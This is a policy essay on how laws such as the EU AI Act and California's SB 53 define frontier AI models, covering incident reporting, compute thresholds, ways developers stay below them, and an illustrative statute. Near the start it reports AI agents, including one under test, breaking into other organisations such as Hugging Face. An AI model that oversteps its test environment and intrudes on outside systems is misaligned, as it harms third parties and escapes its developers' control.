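Some partners already had access to GPT-5.6 Sol. If any of them were in the EU, OpenAI had probably placed the model on the market there, so the exclusion would not apply to the model's part in the attack.

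The best reply is that the legislature clearly meant some duties to begin before release, since the Act's duty to notify the Commission about the compute threshold can arise before training ends. Under a recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The Code's incident duties also apply throughout a model's life, according to act legal. But neither a recital nor a voluntary code can override an exclusion in the law's main text, so a court could still side with OpenAI on the unreleased model.

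The Commission may soon have to take a position. By mid-October the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, because agents from both companies had broken into other organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Office was still assessing their replies on 6 December and that formal investigations could open before the end of the month. Fines could reach 3% of yearly sales, but the Commission has been able to impose them on these developers only since 2 August 2026. A penalty over the July intrusion would therefore probably have to rest on something that continued after that date, such as a failure to file a report.

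California instead sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). That allegation does not depend on whether the intrusion was a critical safety incident, so the case may end without a court interpreting the definition.

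### Who has to report, and when

A better definition of an incident would still apply only to the developers that the law covers. If a small company's distilled model, trained with too little compute to pass any threshold, carried out the same intrusion, none of the three states would require the company to report it. The EU's rules for general-purpose models would require a report only if the model had systemic risk. California and Illinois encourage reports about models below their threshold, but don't require them, and New York's law does not mention them. The victim could report the intrusion to California, which must accept reports from the public, but might never find out which model had carried it out.

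An incident report also comes too late for the first victim. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test, so even a 72-hour reporting deadline would not have protected Hugging Face. The report helps other companies check for the same weakness and helps regulators decide what to require next. But duties to secure a test environment or assess a model before using it must apply before an incident, so the law still needs to identify the developer or the model in advance.

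## What would a frontier AI definition built on the cybersecurity model look like?

Cybersecurity legislators mostly wrote broad terms into statutes and let regulators supply the detail. Whether that method suits frontier AI depends on how similar the two fields are.

### How far the comparison holds

Cybersecurity and AI both change quickly, but cybersecurity definitions have needed little updating. A browser is still a program for reading web pages, and an outage is still a loss of service, whatever software is involved. A frontier model has no fixed function, because it is at the frontier only by comparison with other models. A regulator would therefore have to change the scope of a frontier AI law routinely, whereas the European Commission has not yet changed the scope of the Cyber Resilience Act.

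Mistakes at the edge of a cybersecurity definition also do little harm. CISA's proposed reporting rule would cost industry $1.4 billion across 316,244 organisations, or about $4,400 each over the period of the estimate. Wrongly covering a regional food distributor would cost the company roughly that much, while wrongly leaving it out would mean CISA misses less than one report on average. NIS2 also scales supervision to risk. Authorities check "essential" organisations regularly, but normally investigate "important" ones only after seeing evidence that they broke the rules.

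Frontier AI laws put heavier duties on far fewer companies than cybersecurity laws do. If five developers build the most capable models and the definition misses one, the government loses oversight of a fifth of them. Wrongly covering a developer also costs more, since penalties under SB 53 reach $1 million per violation, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*. It can also be unclear whether a developer is covered, because the European Commission (2025) accepts compute estimates that are off by up to 30%. A developer that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold.

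One reply is that current law mostly requires frontier developers to disclose information, so a developer covered by mistake loses little. This fairly describes California's law. A California State Assembly committee called an earlier draft of SB 53 "light-touch" and noted that it set no particular standards for the safety plans developers must publish. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) also records the legislature's finding that the major developers were already publishing such plans voluntarily.

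The argument that a rough definition is acceptable because the duties are light is weaker for the EU, where developers must also reduce the risks they find. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers. Legislatures also copy each other's definitions, as New York and Illinois did with California's, and a future legislature could use the same words in a law that requires a licence. Legislators who accept a rough definition for light duties should expect others to reuse it for heavier ones.

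A regulator can easily observe most of what cybersecurity law defines, such as whether a company runs a power station or a product is a router, but only the developer knows exactly how much compute it used to train a model. California's review of its own definitions has run into this problem. On its review page, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the California Department of Technology invited comments until the end of May 2026 but asked contributors not to include confidential or proprietary information. Developers usually keep their compute totals confidential, so the department may have to recommend a compute threshold without the figures it most needs.

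The two fields also differ in where the danger comes from, though this difference may be shrinking. Cybersecurity law covers many small organisations partly because attackers can get in through the weakest one. Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of the security company HackerOne, gives this as a reason to hold everyone to the same baseline, and expects the same to apply to AI systems (The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulation of AI and Cybersecurity*). Frontier AI laws are narrow because legislators expect new dangers to appear first in the largest models. As dangerous abilities become cheaper to develop, more of the risk will come from small developers. California's legislature stated in the findings of SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

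### Proposals for a definition that can change

Most reformers agree that somebody should be able to update the definition without a new statute. They differ on what it should measure.

Bommasani and colleagues sort thresholds into four kinds, based on the developer (such as its headcount), the resources used to build the model (such as compute), the model's test results, or its impact (such as its number of commercial users). They recommend starting with the kind that matches the law's purpose and reject using a single measure for all AI rules. A law against AI-assisted hacking would use tests of hacking ability, while a law about society's dependence on a few models would count users. The Commission's research centre has since proposed counting users as a key indicator of systemic risk under the AI Act, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*.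 Counting users would work poorly for open models, because their developers often don't know how many people use them.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses a relative test that covers general-purpose "models and systems" no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has a similar definition that covers only models. Including systems matters when much of a product's ability comes from the software around the model.

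Two think tank proposals would give a role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models. Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, wants Congress to have CAISI consult with industry and develop a capability-based definition and a process for updating it. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for Third Way, Sexton (2026) considers compute a workable proxy for now. Sexton would let officials adjust the threshold and designate models by capability in coordination with CAISI, and would have the states align their rules until Congress acts.

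Neither proposal settles the definition's purpose. Maldonado wants it to identify both today's technological frontier and "tomorrow's greatest risks", but a cheap model that helps someone make a pathogen would be among those risks without being at the frontier. Sexton names seven models from seven companies as the frontier in May 2026 without giving the test used to select them. A regulator that published such a list would have to explain why it excluded other models. CAISI also lacks the power to make binding rules, so Congress would have to grant it that power or have another agency adopt its work, as the Commission does with the financial supervisors' drafts under DORA.

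Arnold and Bernardo concentrate on procedure. They want predictable reviews, a competent updater that can also act between reviews when necessary, and a purpose clause that limits changes. They also point out that a dispute about a threshold is often about one class of company, such as start-ups, and that a carve-out or lighter duties for that class could settle it without moving the threshold. They do not say who the updater should be, while Maldonado and Sexton say little about limits on its power, so the proposals could be combined.

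### An illustrative definition

The definition below combines these ideas with methods from cybersecurity law. It is an illustration, written for a US federal statute with the Commerce Department as regulator and CAISI as its technical adviser. The numbers are examples, not recommendations.

1. Purpose. The law covers general-purpose AI models, and systems built from them, that are among the most capable in the world or that materially increase the risk of mass casualties, major cyberattacks or loss of human control.
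2. Default. The law presumes that it covers a model if training has used, or will use, more than 10^25 operations. The developer may rebut this at any time by showing that the model falls outside the purpose.
3. Power to change the test. The regulator may change the number, or replace or supplement it with test results, compute used while answering, or number of users. It must find that the new test serves the purpose better, that developers can apply it before the relevant duties begin, and that outsiders can check the result. Changes in any one year may not more than double the number of covered developers.
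4. Review. The regulator must publish a decision with reasons every 12 months, even if it changes nothing. New duties begin six months after a change.
5. Designation. The regulator may designate a model or system that fits the purpose but does not meet the test. The developer has 14 days to respond to a draft decision, and can appeal to a court.
6. Inaction. If the regulator misses a review deadline, CAISI's latest published recommendation takes effect after 90 days, within the limits in part 3. If there is no recommendation, the existing test continues.

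**The purpose clause** names two groups of models because a single number cannot capture both. Its wording is vague, and lawyers would argue about what "materially increase" means. But the clause is mainly a guide for the regulator, and developers have a number to apply. The Cyber Resilience Act similarly gives the Commission criteria and manufacturers a list.

**The default number** lets duties begin immediately, unlike those under CIRCIA. The illustration uses 10^25 instead of 10^26 because an efficient leading model may fall below the higher figure, and developers of harmless models can rebut the presumption. The drawback is that the regulator must decide those cases. If 200 developers each sought an exception and each request took one official two weeks, the regulator would need about eight people working full-time for a year. The Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July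 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

Congress could limit that work by borrowing from the Commission's guidelines. The guidelines require the developer to supply the evidence, which can include forecast benchmark results, and do not allow an exception based on the developer's safeguards.

**The power to change the test** covers both what is measured and the threshold, as Bommasani and colleagues recommend. Two of the required findings, that developers can know early whether they are covered and that outsiders can check the result, come from SB 53's instructions to its reviewers. These can conflict, so the regulator would probably keep compute, which developers know early, for duties that begin during training, and use tests of the model, which outsiders can check, for duties that begin at release. The requirement for outside checks would also rule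 out a classified benchmark unless independent experts could examine it.

**The yearly decision** is meant to prevent a delay like the one over the EU's threshold. It does not guarantee a good decision, since a regulator could publish a short explanation each year of why nothing needs to change. Reviewing the definition every year also encourages more frequent lobbying.

**Designation** follows the EU's example but extends to systems, and it lets a developer respond before the decision and appeal immediately afterwards. But a developer could publish a model's weights within 14 days, so a real statute would probably need an emergency power to act immediately.

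**The inaction rule** was the hardest to write. If inaction made the duties lapse, developers would gain from delay. An automatic formula would avoid this, but Ansari notes that the AI Act has none. Ansari also says that frontier training compute doubles about every six months. A formula that followed this rate from August 2024, when the Act entered into force, would have raised the EU's threshold about 25-fold by December 2026, to roughly 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Like any rising threshold, it would exclude some models that are still dangerous but were trained with less compute.

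The illustration instead follows US toy safety law. A revised industry standard for toys becomes binding 180 days after the consumer safety agency receives notice of it, unless the agency finds within 90 days that the revision does not improve safety. The law therefore changes even if the agency does nothing. However, CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so a secretary who opposed any change could also block its recommendation. An independent panel would be harder to block but would need its own staff and access to confidential data.

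### Six cases

The table applies the three definitions to four invented models or systems and two kinds of regulator.

| Case | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | Illustrative definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model distilled from a leading one, 5 × 10^24 operations | Only if it matches the best models or the Commission designates it | Not covered | Only if designated, or if the regulator adopts a suitable capability test |
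| Large but outdated model, 2 × 10^26 operations | Covered, with no clear way out | Covered, with no way out | Covered until the developer rebuts the presumption |
| A thousand agents running on a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations | Only if the model itself qualifies or the Commission designates it | Not covered | The regulator can designate the whole system |
| Model used only inside its company, 3 × 10^26 operations | Depends on what the company uses it for | Covered, but with no public report on the model | Covered from the start of training |
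| Regulator never acts | 10^25 stays | 10^26 stays; the agency could only advise anyway | CAISI's recommendation takes effect, if there is one |
| Regulator suddenly widens the scope | Parliament or the Council can block the change | Impossible without a new statute | Allowed up to a doubling, with six months' notice |

The EU result for the distilled model depends on how its developer made the training data. Suppose a model with 200 billion parameters generates 5 trillion tokens, which takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and a model with 100 billion parameters is trained on them, which takes another 3 × 10^24, for a total of 5 × 10^24. If the developer had generated four times as much text and kept only the best quarter, the total would be 1.1 × 10^25, because the Commission's guidelines include the compute used to generate discarded data. But they exclude the compute used to generate publicly accessible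 data, so a developer that published its training text would count only 3 × 10^24. They also expressly exclude the compute used to train the larger model.

A company that distils its own covered model may still have duties for the smaller one, since the guidelines treat later development by the same provider as part of the original model's lifecycle. The guidelines are unclear on whether this applies when the smaller model has a large training run of its own. California counts the original training run as well as later fine-tuning, so a lightly modified copy of a covered model may also be a frontier model. However, the company that modified it is not a frontier developer unless it used the threshold amount of compute itself.

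Ansari cites research that identifies four ways besides distillation to stay below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using unusually large amounts of compute on answers. The regulator can deal with occasional cases by designation. If these methods became common, it would have to change the measure, because it could not investigate every small model separately.

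The EU's difficulty with the outdated model is timing. A developer presents its arguments with its original notification, when the model is new and probably close to the frontier. The guidelines describe no later procedure for a model that has fallen behind, unless the Commission designated it individually. The illustration lets a developer apply at any time. Arnold and Bernardo suggest that a regulator could also exempt a model that has fallen out of use, or one that has not materially contributed to the relevant risk after months of deployment. The second exemption should be temporary, because a few months without harm are weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters.

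None of the three definitions fully settles who is responsible for the thousand agents. One company may have trained the model, another may have written the software that coordinates the agents, and a customer may have set them to work. CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), a paper from a European think tank, argues that such arrangements already strain the AI Act's simpler assumptions about who supplies what to whom. Sexton likewise warns that rules for models will miss agentic systems. Under the illustration, the regulator could designate the system, but Congress would still have to decide which company had the duties. The supplier of the coordinating software is probably the best choice for a commercial product, but a customer who builds a system from free parts has no such supplier.

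California covers models used only inside the company better than the EU does. SB 53 applies once training begins, and a large developer's safety plan must cover risks from internal use, although the developer does not have to publish a transparency report until it makes the model available to others. In the EU, the Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for third parties, or affects people's rights in the EU. A model that answers customers' emails would probably qualify. One that only helps design the company's next model might not, even though a mistake in that work could affect every later product.

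A regulator that never acts would undo much of the illustration's advantage. The distilled model and the agents would stay outside the law until the regulator designated them, and the outdated model would stay inside until it ruled on the developer's request. The inaction rule would not fix this because it updates only the general test. Congress could let developers go to court over an unanswered request. Giving the public a similar remedy when the regulator ignores a dangerous model would be harder, because outsiders rarely have evidence of what the model can do.

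The limit on sudden expansion could also keep the regulator from responding quickly to a new danger. Suppose the law covers ten developers, and a new training method lets 40 small companies build models that can attack power grids. The regulator could expand the general definition to cover only ten of those companies that year. It could designate others one at a time, but if the companies released their models within a few weeks of each other, it would need Congress to lift the limit.
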